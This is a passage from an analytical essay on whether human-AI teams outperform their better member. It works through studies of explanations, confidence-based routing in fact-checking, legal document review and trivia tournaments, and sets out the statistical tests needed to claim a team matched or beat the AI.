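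Bansal and colleagues also tested whether explanations would help. Some participants saw highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, and others saw highlights for the alternative too. A third version showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. The researchers also tried explanations written by a human expert. None of these made people significantly more accurate than seeing just the AI's suggestion and its confidence. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

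### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations rarely help unless people can use them to check the answer, which would account for this result. Highlighted words show what influenced the AI, but someone who reads them still doesn't know whether the review is fake.

Their clearest example is a maze. If the AI only reports that there is a way through, a person who doubts it has to search for one. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. Even a person who is better at mazes than the AI can benefit, because checking a route takes much less effort than finding one. The check can confirm that there is a way through, but a bad route doesn't prove that there is none.

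They supported the argument with a table of published results. It has 29 entries, some of them from the same paper:

| Result | Entries | Could people check the answer from the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Team did not beat both members | 21 | no |
| Team beat both members | 5 | yes |
| Ambiguous | 3 | no |

The five successes involved trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Two of the three ambiguous entries are from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. In all three ambiguous entries, teams also passed the strict test when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanations may not have helped.

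Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations were checkable, and the apparently perfect split supports the theory they were arguing for. They also chose studies of explanations rather than a representative sample of human-AI teams, so five in 29 is not an estimate of how often teams pass the strict test.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the newer one, explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people, but Vaccaro and colleagues call their analysis of such factors exploratory. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways.

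Another possibility is that people need practice with feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the research had neglected ways of helping participants learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Teams that got this feedback did somewhat better relative to the better of the human and AI alone, though the evidence was tentative. When teams saw explanations of the AI's suggestions, they tended to beat that benchmark if participants also got feedback and to fall short of it if they didn't.

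Someone who sees outcomes can plausibly learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. But these comparisons are between different experiments, and the paper recommends experiments that vary feedback directly. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned the right answer after every question. Their teams passed the strict test, which is consistent with the reanalysis, but showing explanations did not improve their results beyond showing the AI's confidence alone.

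### Decisions, creative work and divided work

About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people choose between set options. On these tasks, the average team scored 0.27 below the better agent. About 10% came from creative tasks such as writing text or making images, where the average team scored 0.19 above the better agent. That advantage is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

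Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work suits teams because it mixes inspiration, which people can supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does well. In the newer analysis, generative AI's lead over people was concentrated in decisions, and the two were closer on creative tasks. So teams may also do better at creative work for a simpler reason, which is that the AI has less of a lead there.

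When people and AI are each better at different parts of a job, it seems wasteful for both to do all of it. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate subtasks in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In the newer analysis, dividing the work was associated with better team results relative to both unaided people and the better of human and AI alone. Teams can also divide up whole cases, with the AI deciding some and people deciding the rest.

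### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. Skilled human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated these labels as the truth.

The AI fact-checker checked each sentence 50 times. Each time, it broke the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers discarded attempts in the wrong format and took the most common verdict from the rest. They used the share of attempts that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence, which predicted fairly well how often the AI was right.

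For comparison, 475 people recruited online rated the same sentences without the AI, though they could search the web. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, so the researchers could also take a majority vote. They then tried accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise using the raters' majority vote.

| | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Average human rater | 75.1% |
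| Majority vote of human raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with low-confidence sentences sent to unaided people | 89.3% |
| AI, with low-confidence sentences sent to people who see its evidence | 91.3% |

Only 280 sentences fell at or below the threshold. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Both did worse than on the full set, but the AI's accuracy fell much further. Giving these sentences to the humans added about 30 correct answers, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

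A routing rule with a panel of human raters passed the strict test because it identified a group of cases where people did better than the AI, even though the AI was far better overall. No one had to judge whether the AI was right. The usual arrangement, in which a person gives the final answer on every case, failed the strict test here. People who decided every sentence themselves with the AI's help did better than without it, but still didn't beat the AI.

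The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. The gain doesn't depend on that exact figure, because a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. But the no-free-lunch theorem implies that a fixed rule that works on one set of cases can do harm on another. Anyone who adopts such a rule would need to check it on new sentences, and again whenever the AI or the raters change.

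### Evidence without a verdict

When hard cases are sent to people, showing them the AI's opinion might do more harm than good, because the AI was less accurate than the raters on the 280 sentences. In a second round, the researchers gave nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output, while a tenth group worked without it. The table compares some of the nine groups with the unaided raters, and "no clear change" means that the difference was not statistically significant.

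| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | better | no clear change |
| Verdict only | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | better | worse |
| All of these and confidence | better | worse |
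| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

The study defines over-reliance as doing worse than unaided raters on the sentences that the AI got wrong. By this measure, raters over-relied on the AI when its verdict came with a confidence score or with reasoning. These kinds of help also raised accuracy the most when the AI was right. Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdicts were correct on 86% of those sentences, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. These gains roughly cancelled out the losses on sentences that the AI got wrong.

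Showing the search results and quotations without any verdict worked best. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and from 61.5% to 64.0% where it was wrong, though the second difference could be chance. Overall accuracy on the 280 sentences was 73.3%, against a reported 69.3% for unaided raters. (The two unaided figures imply an overall accuracy nearer 67%, so the size of the gain is a little uncertain.)

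This fits with what Fok and Weld argued. A rater can read a quotation and judge whether it supports the sentence, even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

To get the 91.3% figure, the researchers ran another round with more raters, all of whom could see the quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, up from 71.3% for the unaided majority in the first round. Some of this large gain may have come from practice, because the new round was open to everyone who had taken part before.

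### What practice changed

In a third round, practice raised unaided raters' average accuracy on the full set to 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing still beat both the AI and the people, at 90.3% accuracy, but the quotations no longer helped significantly on the low-confidence sentences. The full output, with verdicts and confidence, now made raters less accurate overall than they were unaided.

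The best form of help for a beginner may therefore be useless or even harmful to the same person a few weeks later. The two-point advantage of showing evidence, 91.3% against 89.3%, is also hard to interpret, because the 89.3% came from raters in the first round, before they had practised. The third round made a fairer comparison, between equally practised raters with and without the quotations, and the advantage disappeared.

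Routing did better than any form of assistance. But it needs several people to rate each uncertain sentence, so part of its success comes from having a panel rather than one person.

### Law students checking court cases

Two experiments from 2026 used the usual arrangement, in which people make the final decision in every case. Both used AI models from 2024 and 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so even these results provide little evidence about the strongest models now available.

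Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in which the person being sued never responds. A court can then rule for the company claiming the debt, but it is supposed to check first that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes per case. The court had rejected none of 92 sampled requests on the requirements in question, but the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

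They built an assistant that reads the documents, reports whether each requirement is satisfied and cites the passages that support its answer. Then they trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Each group completed 204 reviews.

The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time. The table gives accuracy on each of the seven requirements. The last column, calculated from the number of defects, gives the score someone would get by approving everything without reading it.

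| Requirement | Defects in 204 reviews | Students alone (H) | AI alone (A) | Students with AI (T) | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
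| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

The AI did better than the unaided students on all seven requirements, and the team did better than the AI on six. At face value, the team passed the strict test six times in the situation where teams usually fail. But its average lead over the AI was only about one point, or two reviews in 204, and Worledge and colleagues say they have not shown it to be statistically significant. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the team beat the AI. It is good evidence of augmentation, because the team's lead over unaided students is much more secure.

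The last column shows a problem with using accuracy here. Approving everything would have scored about 94% on average, the same as the students with the assistant, because most of the paperwork was in order, but it would have missed all 89 defects. The reported rates imply that the students with the assistant caught about 75 defects and those without it caught about 67. A court that cares more about wrongful judgments than needless rejections should run the tests on a measure that gives missed defects more weight. The accuracies in the table can't show whether the team would still beat the AI on that measure.

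Students in the assisted group caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. The citations may have limited this, since they let students check the AI's answer against the documents. The experiment had no version without citations, so it can't show how much difference they made.

### Trivia players with two AIs

Teams passed more clearly in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a study of two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. Each team had up to three people and two AIs, which the players picked before each round. On the relevant questions, the players first agreed on an answer without help, then saw both AIs' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, before settling on a final answer.

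| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.6% |
| Players or at least one AI | 81.2% |
| Final answer | 81.7% |

The final answers were 22 points more accurate than a randomly chosen AI and 39 points more accurate than the players' first answers. They were also more accurate than an imaginary player who always knew which of the two AIs to copy. Their accuracy was slightly above 81.2%, the highest accuracy possible by choosing between the available answers. This was possible only because players sometimes worked out a correct answer after everyone had been wrong (pattern 001).

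According to Gor and colleagues, players kept their own correct answers 98% of the time and adopted correct AI answers 94% of the time. The clinicians in the four failed studies, by contrast, rejected most of the AI's useful corrections. Trivia players may find it easier to accept the AI's answers because in about half of the cases they had no first answer or weren't confident in it. Someone who can't recall a name may also recognise it when an AI suggests it, and can then check it against the clues.

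Several features of the tournament favoured the teams. The question writers tried to write questions that neither people nor AI could easily answer alone but on which their strengths would complement each other, which left the teams plenty of room to improve on both. The players were experts working in groups, and they had a second chance to discuss each question, which might have raised their scores a little even without the AIs. The AI systems also varied widely in accuracy, from about 30% to 80%. A team's lead over the AIs it worked with is therefore much larger than its lead over the best system in the tournament, which was nearly as accurate as the teams.

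The players got better at using the AIs as the rounds went on. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which players chose the right one rose from 27% to 75%. Players could see during play which systems made mistakes, and most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis left out this kind of learning. But when players started with a wrong answer and one AI repeated it, they still failed to adopt a correct answer from the other AI 64.5% of the time.

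## Why does the choice of test depend on assumptions about expertise?

The trivia players sometimes knew things that neither AI did, and they could often recognise a right answer when an AI suggested one. A team without these advantages may do as well as it can and still fail the strict test. Whether it is reasonable to expect a team to beat both its members therefore depends on what each can contribute.

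### Four assumptions

Claims about expertise often run together four separate assumptions:

- which agent is more accurate on average
- whether the weaker agent has any information that the stronger one lacks
- whether the person can recognise the cases where that information matters
- whether the person knows how accurate each agent is

None of these determines the others. An AI may be far more accurate than a doctor and still lack information the doctor has. The doctor may be right on some cases that the AI gets wrong but be unable to tell which ones. Someone with nothing to add can do well by deferring to the AI, but only if they know it is better.

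Campagner and colleagues link the ability to recognise such cases to what psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well people's confidence tracks whether they are right. One way to measure it is to pair right answers with wrong ones at random and count how often the person was more confident in the right one. A result of 50% means that the person's confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But a high result isn't enough for a team to beat its better member. If a doctor feels sure only about easy scans, and the AI gets those right too, the doctor's confidence doesn't help decide when to overrule the AI.

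The table shows how four imaginary pairs would do if the person behaved as well as their knowledge allowed.

| Pair | H | A | Best conduct | T | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a stronger AI | 60% | 90% | accept every suggestion | 90% | fail |
| Expert with a weaker AI | 90% | 70% | look again when the AI disagrees | 92% | pass |
| Two equals with different information | 75% | 75% | follow whoever has the relevant facts | 85% | pass |
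| Expert with a stronger AI that lacks some facts | 70% | 80% | accept suggestions unless those facts matter | 84% | pass |

All four pass the lenient test.

### A novice with a stronger AI

This novice is right only when the AI is also right, so the best policy is to accept every suggestion. That policy passes the lenient test but not the strict one.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves that if either the person or the AI is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, the team cannot beat the better one. The proof assumes that the team's average loss on each kind of case lies between the person's and the AI's. The proof is sound, but it also assumes that the team can't tell cases of the same kind apart. An AI that is better at every kind of scan may still misread a particular scan that a doctor reads correctly, and the doctor may have noticed why the AI is wrong.

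The novice also has to know that the AI is better, and being told its accuracy may not be enough. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether someone would want a second date. Even when the researchers told them that the AI was 90% or 95% accurate, their final answers agreed with it only about 80% of the time. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a person who rejects 20 of every 100 suggestions rejects at least 15 correct ones, so the team can't score more than 85%.

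He and colleagues wondered whether people had trouble understanding the percentage. In a loan-prediction task with 281 participants, they used analogies to explain what an accuracy of 75% means. The analogies had no significant effect on how people relied on the AI, and a second study with 248 participants also found that they were not enough. The researchers think people probably overestimated their own ability. That would explain why information about the AI had so little effect, because people need to know both their own accuracy and the AI's to decide whether to defer.

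People also need to know how accurate the AI is at the specific task. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 611 participants play farmers who predicted how much water two fictional crops would need. For one crop, participants received a simple rule that made them fairly accurate. The other was much harder, and they had to work out a rule themselves. They could delegate either prediction to an AI. When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, people delegated less on the easy one, even though the AI's predictions for the easy crop were still the best possible. When it made systematic errors on the easy crop, they delegated more on the hard one. A general loss of trust could explain the first result but not the increase in delegation.

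### An expert with a weaker AI

An AI that is less accurate than an expert can still catch some of the expert's mistakes. Suppose the expert gets 90 of 100 cases right. The AI is right on 4 of the 10 cases the expert gets wrong, and wrong on 24 that the expert gets right. If the expert reviews these 28 cases, corrects three mistakes and changes one right answer to a wrong one, accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

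If the expert can't pick out the four useful corrections, the best policy is to ignore the AI. T is then 90%, which passes the lenient test and fails the strict one. The failure is informative here because it means the AI hasn't improved the expert's accuracy, so a hospital would have little reason to buy it.

### Two equals with different information

Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose 50 sick and 50 healthy patients. They are equally accurate, but the doctor tends to miss illness and the AI tends to raise false alarms.

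| | Doctor | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients diagnosed correctly | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Healthy patients diagnosed correctly | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

If the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent within each group of patients, both are right on 54 patients and they disagree on 42. A team that always chose the right answer when they disagreed would be right 96% of the time. But a team that sees only the two answers can't do better than 75%, because the doctor and the AI are each right in three of the six cases where only the doctor diagnoses illness, and in 18 of the 36 where only the AI does.

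To do better, the doctor has to know more about the case, for example, that the patient moved during the scan or takes a drug that explains the symptoms. If the doctor uses facts like these to settle 20 of the disagreements and guesses on the other 22, the team gets 54 + 20 + 11 = 85 right.

The lenient test is almost useless for this pair, because someone who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would also average 75%. Only the strict test shows whether the doctor has used the extra information. There may be no extra information, even when the two agents are separate and equally good. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes a study in which people and the AI made largely the same mistakes, which limited how much people could gain from seeing the AI's confidence.

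### An expert with a stronger AI that lacks some facts

Meehl's man with the broken leg belongs here. The formula is better on average, but the observer knows something that the formula leaves out.

Suppose the person is right on 70 of 100 cases and the AI on 80, and that in 10 cases only the person is right. In four of those ten, the person knows a fact that the AI lacks, and in the other six the person is right by luck. If the person overrules the AI only in those four cases, the team scores 84%. If the person also overrules the AI in eight cases where it was right, because they imagine exceptions, the team scores 76% and fails both tests.

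Meehl had good reason to think that people overrule formulas too often. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) recounts that researchers have known since at least 1954 that simple formulas often predict better than experts. Meehl later remarked that no other controversy in social science had so many varied studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction". But people still make most high-stakes predictions. One explanation is that they have information missing from the data, such as what an emergency doctor learns by talking to a patient.

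Comparing the expert's accuracy with the algorithm's can't show whether this explanation is right. Suppose an outcome depends on a recorded fact X and an unrecorded fact U. An algorithm uses X precisely but has no access to U. An expert sees both but notices only whether each is high or low, and judges somewhat inconsistently. The algorithm can be much more accurate overall, even though the expert's predictions contain information about U that no algorithm could get from X.

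Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, used this example to motivate a statistical test, which works as follows:

1. Find pairs of patients whose recorded data are nearly identical.
2. In each pair, swap the doctors' decisions with a probability of one half, and repeat the whole exercise many times to create many shuffled data sets.
3. Count how often the shuffled decisions fit what the patients turned out to need at least as well as the real decisions did.

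If doctors had no information beyond the recorded data, their real decisions should fit the outcomes no better than the shuffled ones. Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to hospitalise patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They compared the decisions with a standard risk score that uses nine recorded inputs. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors were using information not included in the score.

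The patients in a pair are only nearly identical, so a doctor may sometimes be responding to a small difference in the recorded data. The test also covers only one of the four assumptions. It can show that doctors' decisions contain extra information, but not that doctors who saw the score would know when to overrule it. Alur and colleagues therefore treat extra information as necessary but not sufficient for complementarity.

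Campagner and colleagues formalize Meehl's idea by requiring that the person sometimes be right when the AI misses a disease and sometimes be right when it raises a false alarm. A coin toss would also meet this condition, so meeting it doesn't show that anyone can identify those cases.

### Should a novice who defers fail?

The main objection to the strict test is that the novice did the best anyone could and still failed. Under Schemmer's definition, the novice's reliance on the AI was inappropriate. Ferrario and colleagues give the extreme example of an AI that never makes a mistake. No team can beat it, yet a person who always defers to it will always be right. The same problem arises with imperfect AIs. If an AI is 99% accurate, even flawless judgement could improve the team's result in only one case in a hundred.

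The best reply is that the strict test evaluates the pairing of human and AI, not the novice, and Bansal's developer needs that evaluation to decide whether to pay for a person. But on this view a person can behave perfectly in a team that fails the test, so the test can't also define appropriate reliance.

### Should someone who never looks pass?

The lenient test has the opposite problem. Suppose two doctors each review 100 cases with the 80% accurate AI that lacks some facts. One accepts every suggestion without opening a file, scores 80% and passes. The other is more conscientious and reads every file, but fails with 79% after correctly overruling the AI on four cases and wrongly overruling it on five.

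In the lenient test's defence, patients are better off with the doctor who scores 80%. The hospital shouldn't reward reading the file if doing so causes more mistakes than it prevents. The novice, who has nothing to add, would waste time by reading it.

The defence is much weaker for a doctor who could have recognised the four exceptions, because that doctor passed despite giving up four right answers in every hundred. Passing also doesn't show that the doctor would notice if the AI began to fail. Fok and Weld write that it is arguably naive to think people provide meaningful oversight once explanations have persuaded them to trust an AI blindly.

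Requiring the team to beat the AI is unfair to a novice who has nothing to add, while requiring only a tie is too easy on an expert who knows relevant facts. Choosing a test therefore requires some evidence of what the person can add.

### Users who are better or worse than average

Studies usually average H over many people, but the same AI may be better than one user and worse than another. Suppose an 80% accurate AI advises a senior doctor and a trainee, who see equal numbers of patients.

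| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Senior doctor | 88% | 84% |
| Trainee | 52% | 82% |
| Average | 70% | 83% |

The team's average accuracy of 83% passes the strict test because it is above both 70% and 80%. But the senior doctor does worse with the AI than without it. If the hospital gave the AI only to the trainee, average accuracy would be 85%.

Advising doctors to defer to the AI more would help many trainees but further harm the senior doctor. An answer-first study can reveal this because it records each doctor's unaided answers. If H is measured in a separate group, researchers can't tell which users were better than the AI when unaided.

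Averages can also hide differences between patients. Ferrario and colleagues warn that a team may beat both its members overall and still do worse for some groups.

### When a better model replaces the old one

A team that passes the test can fail it with a new model, even if the person's behavior doesn't change. Suppose a 90% accurate AI replaces the 80% accurate one, and the person still accepts 85% of useful corrections and rejects 70% of harmful ones.

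| Per 100 cases | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 66 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 24 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 6 |
| AI alone | 80 | 90 |
| Team | 84 | 89.2 |

The team used to pass both tests and now fails both, even though it diagnoses more patients correctly than before. The person used to overrule the AI correctly seven times and wrongly three times. Now they do so correctly 2.8 times and wrongly 3.6 times, because the new AI makes fewer mistakes for them to catch. A hospital that judged the team only by whether it passed would reject an upgrade that makes its diagnoses more accurate. It would do better to keep the new model and help the person overrule it more selectively.

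Users may need time to develop what Campagner and colleagues call a "theory of machine", a practical understanding of where a system works well and where it fails. A new model can make this understanding out of date, especially if it makes different kinds of mistakes. If the new model also reads the notes that only the expert used to see, the expert may have nothing left to add and should behave like the novice. Ferrario and colleagues therefore recommend that institutions tell users about updates and test the team again when the model changes.

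### Time and money

Fok and Weld also count a team as complementary if it uses fewer resources to make decisions than either member would alone. A team that is only as accurate as its better member may still be worth having if it saves time.

Ferrario and colleagues consider the more common worry, which is that a gain in accuracy may cost too much. They propose a formula for teams that beat both members:

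net gain = Δ − λ × c

Here Δ is the better member's loss minus the team's loss, and c is the cost of the interaction. The institution chooses λ, the smallest reduction in loss it will accept per unit of cost.

Suppose that over 1,000 scans the AI alone makes 200 errors and the team makes 160, but the person spends five minutes on each scan. The team avoids 40 errors and uses 5,000 minutes of the person's time. If the hospital requires at least one avoided error per hour of work, λ is 1/60 and the net gain is 40 − 83 = −43. If it requires only one every three hours, λ is 1/180 and the net gain is 40 − 28 = +12. The team passes the strict test in both cases, but the avoided errors justify the person's time only in the second.

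Ferrario and colleagues suggest that high-risk institutions such as hospitals would set λ high because they want to limit interaction. Scarce staff are a reason to do this, but the seriousness of errors is a reason to set λ low, since a hospital should be willing to spend longer preventing a death than preventing a minor inconvenience. The formula also leaves out teams that match their better member and save time, because it applies only when Δ is above zero.

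Ferrario and colleagues illustrate a gain not worth pursuing with Clarice, a forensic examiner who uses a voice-comparison tool. She and the tool usually agree, and together they do only slightly better than the better of the two would alone. Each extra round of checking takes up her scarce time, requires documentation she can defend in court, and delays investigations and hearings. They conclude that the laboratory should welcome small gains when they take little extra time and effort, but not make them a target.

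### When some errors are worse than others

A team can tie with its members on accuracy and still beat them when some errors matter more than others. In the earlier example, the doctor misses illness and the AI raises false alarms. Campagner and colleagues describe two rules for combining such answers. Under "diagnostic alertness", the team diagnoses illness if either member does, and under "diagnostic skepticism", only if both do. In the last column, one missed illness counts as much as five false alarms.

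| | Missed illnesses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 20 | 5 | 75% | 105 |
| AI alone | 5 | 20 | 75% | 45 |
| Alertness | 2 | 23 | 75% | 33 |
| Skepticism | 23 | 2 | 75% | 117 |

The choice of measure matters more here than the choice of test. Alertness passes the lenient test but fails the strict one when measured by accuracy, and it passes both when measured by cost. Skepticism is equally accurate but fails both tests when measured by cost.

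### When the law requires a person

Where a person must make the decision, augmentation is reason enough to give them the AI. The AI's own accuracy is still worth knowing, because the lenient test shows whether keeping a person in charge reduces accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the team 75%, the requirement leads to five more wrong decisions in every hundred. Lawmakers may accept those errors in order to have someone who can explain the decision and answer for it, but they should know how many there are.

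An agency can also design the AI around the people who use it. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where workers make the final decisions. The agency gave its algorithm only historical information so that only the workers had explicit information about current concerns. The study found complementarity and suggests that this design may have contributed to it, partly by reminding workers that their diligence and expertise mattered.

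Withholding information from the algorithm is one way to create a pair in which the expert knows things the AI doesn't. But it can also make the algorithm less accurate, and therefore easier to beat. *Better Together?* therefore recommends withholding information only if the algorithm can still predict well without it. Where possible, an agency should also compare its team with an algorithm that has all the data.

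### When the person is there to catch mistakes

Neither test measures quite the right thing when a person's main role is to check the AI, as it can be in some organisations. Suppose a hospital's AI is right on 9,900 of 10,000 cases. A reviewer who approves everything passes the lenient test at 99% but catches none of the 100 mistakes. Another reviewer catches 40 of them but wrongly overrules the AI 60 times, so the team scores 98.8% and fails both tests. If the 40 mistakes included several lethal drug doses and the 60 wrong objections only caused short delays, the hospital should prefer the second reviewer.

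A team can't beat the AI without correcting some of its mistakes, so passing the strict test is evidence that the reviewer's check works. But a team can also fail when the check works, because the reviewer may catch some important mistakes while raising a larger number of wrong but harmless objections. The share of the AI's serious mistakes that the reviewer stops is a more direct measure.

The two aims can also need different designs. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites evidence that contrastive explanations, which give reasons for more than one answer, make people less likely to accept wrong suggestions but more likely to reject right ones. This tradeoff could be worthwhile for a safety check, even if it lowers the team's accuracy.

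### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating complementarity as the gold standard for human-AI teams and treat it as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable.

The argument starts from process reliabilism, a theory associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The argument applies this theory to a person and an AI working together under a fixed procedure. On this view, a patient is justified in accepting the team's diagnosis if and only if the procedure is reliable for diagnoses of that kind.

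The patient then needs evidence of reliability. Ferrario and colleagues divide this evidence into three types: how well the team performs, whether the task and data make scientific sense, and whether the institution trains its staff and monitors results. A record of complementarity belongs to the first type, because it indicates that either member would have been less reliable alone. This past record can give a patient some reason to accept today's diagnosis, which answers the complaint that nobody can measure complementarity until the right answers are known.

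On this account, complementarity isn't necessary for reliability, because deferring to a perfect AI is reliable, and it isn't sufficient, because two poor decision-makers may do better together and still do badly. Ferrario and colleagues mention in a footnote that counting ties as complementarity would deal with the perfect AI. This amounts to adopting the lenient test, but they keep the strict definition. In the same footnote they suggest requiring a minimum improvement, but this wouldn't help, since no team can improve on a perfect AI.

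They are right that complementarity doesn't define reliability, but it is also weaker evidence of reliability than they suggest. A team that is right 65% of the time, with members who score 55% and 60% alone, shows complementarity. A team that is right 98.5% of the time, with members who score 90% and 99% alone, does not, but any patient should prefer the second team. The patient needs to know T, which a study has to measure anyway before it can apply either test.

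The same problem affects their example of Jack, a mathematics student who uses an unreliable chatbot but checks its work carefully. Jack and the chatbot often correct each other's mistakes, so Lloyd, who has forgotten his homework, has some reason to accept Jack's answers. But Lloyd mainly needs to know how often those answers are right. Whether Jack would have done worse without the chatbot makes no difference to him.

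Complementarity could be a better predictor of how a team will perform when conditions change. Suppose two teams are both right 90% of the time, one because a novice accepts everything from a 90% accurate AI, and the other because the person and the AI correct each other. If a faulty update reduces both AIs' accuracy to 60%, the novice's team also falls to 60%. The other team should do better if the person can still recognise the AI's mistakes. This is a plausible reason to value a record of complementarity, but Ferrario and colleagues argue from examples and offer no data on whether such teams hold up better. The share of wrong suggestions that people reject would also be more direct evidence than passing the strict test.

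A developer who is free to automate still has good reason to aim for complementarity, where the team beats both the human and the AI working alone. Ferrario and colleagues' argument doesn't show otherwise, because they ask whether a patient should accept the team's answer, whereas Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether to deploy a team when the AI could work alone.

Their advice that regulators should not require complementarity is easier to defend. Suppose that doctors are 75% accurate, their AI is 80% accurate and the team is 79% accurate. The team fails the strict test because it is less accurate than the AI alone. If the hospital switches to an AI that is only 70% accurate and the team's accuracy falls to 77%, the team passes, although patients get more wrong diagnoses. Requiring teams to pass the lenient test would also give hospitals an incentive to use a less accurate AI, but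 setting a minimum value for T would not.

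## How can a study show that a team matched or beat the better agent?

Both tests compare true accuracies, but a study only estimates H, A and T from a limited number of people and cases. If a team scores 80% and its AI 81%, the team's true accuracy may be lower than the AI's, equal to it or higher. Researchers therefore have to rule out chance, and they need different evidence for each test.

### "No significant difference" is not a match

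The usual statistical test measures how surprising the data would be if two scores were really equal. If the data aren't very surprising, researchers report no significant difference. This doesn't show that the team matched the better agent. As *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out, recruiting fewer participants makes a non-significant result more likely, but it doesn't bring the two scores any closer.

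The mistake used to be very common in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 92 doctors read up to five written cases and said how they would manage each patient. Doctors using their normal resources scored 35.7%, doctors who could also use GPT-4 scored 43.0%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The trial is good evidence of augmentation, meaning that doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it, since the interval for their gain was 2.7 to 10.2 points. The researchers also reported that GPT-4 alone scored "comparably" to the doctors using it. But the 95% confidence interval for the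 team's score minus the AI's ran from −9.0 to +7.2 points, which is too wide to show whether the team matched or beat GPT-4 alone.

### Showing that a team is no worse

No study can prove with complete precision that T is at least as high as A. Even a team exactly as accurate as its AI will score below the AI in about half of all studies. Researchers therefore set a non-inferiority margin before they see the data, which is the largest shortfall they will still count as "no worse". A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the team is worse by at least this margin, and the data have to refute that assumption.

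The researcher calculates a 95% interval for T − A and checks whether its lower end is above minus the margin. With a margin of 2 points, an interval from −1.5 to +3 passes and one from −2.5 to +3 fails, although both include zero. The lenient test also requires T to be at least as high as H, so the team has to pass the same check against the person alone.

There is no universal rule for choosing the margin. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest that researchers ask what smallest difference would change a decision, such as whether to change clinical practice, and that they state and justify their answer. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the team could count as matching GPT-4 only if the margin was more than 9 points. But GPT-4 alone scored about 7 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it, so with a margin that wide, doctors who ignored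 GPT-4 altogether could also count as matching it.

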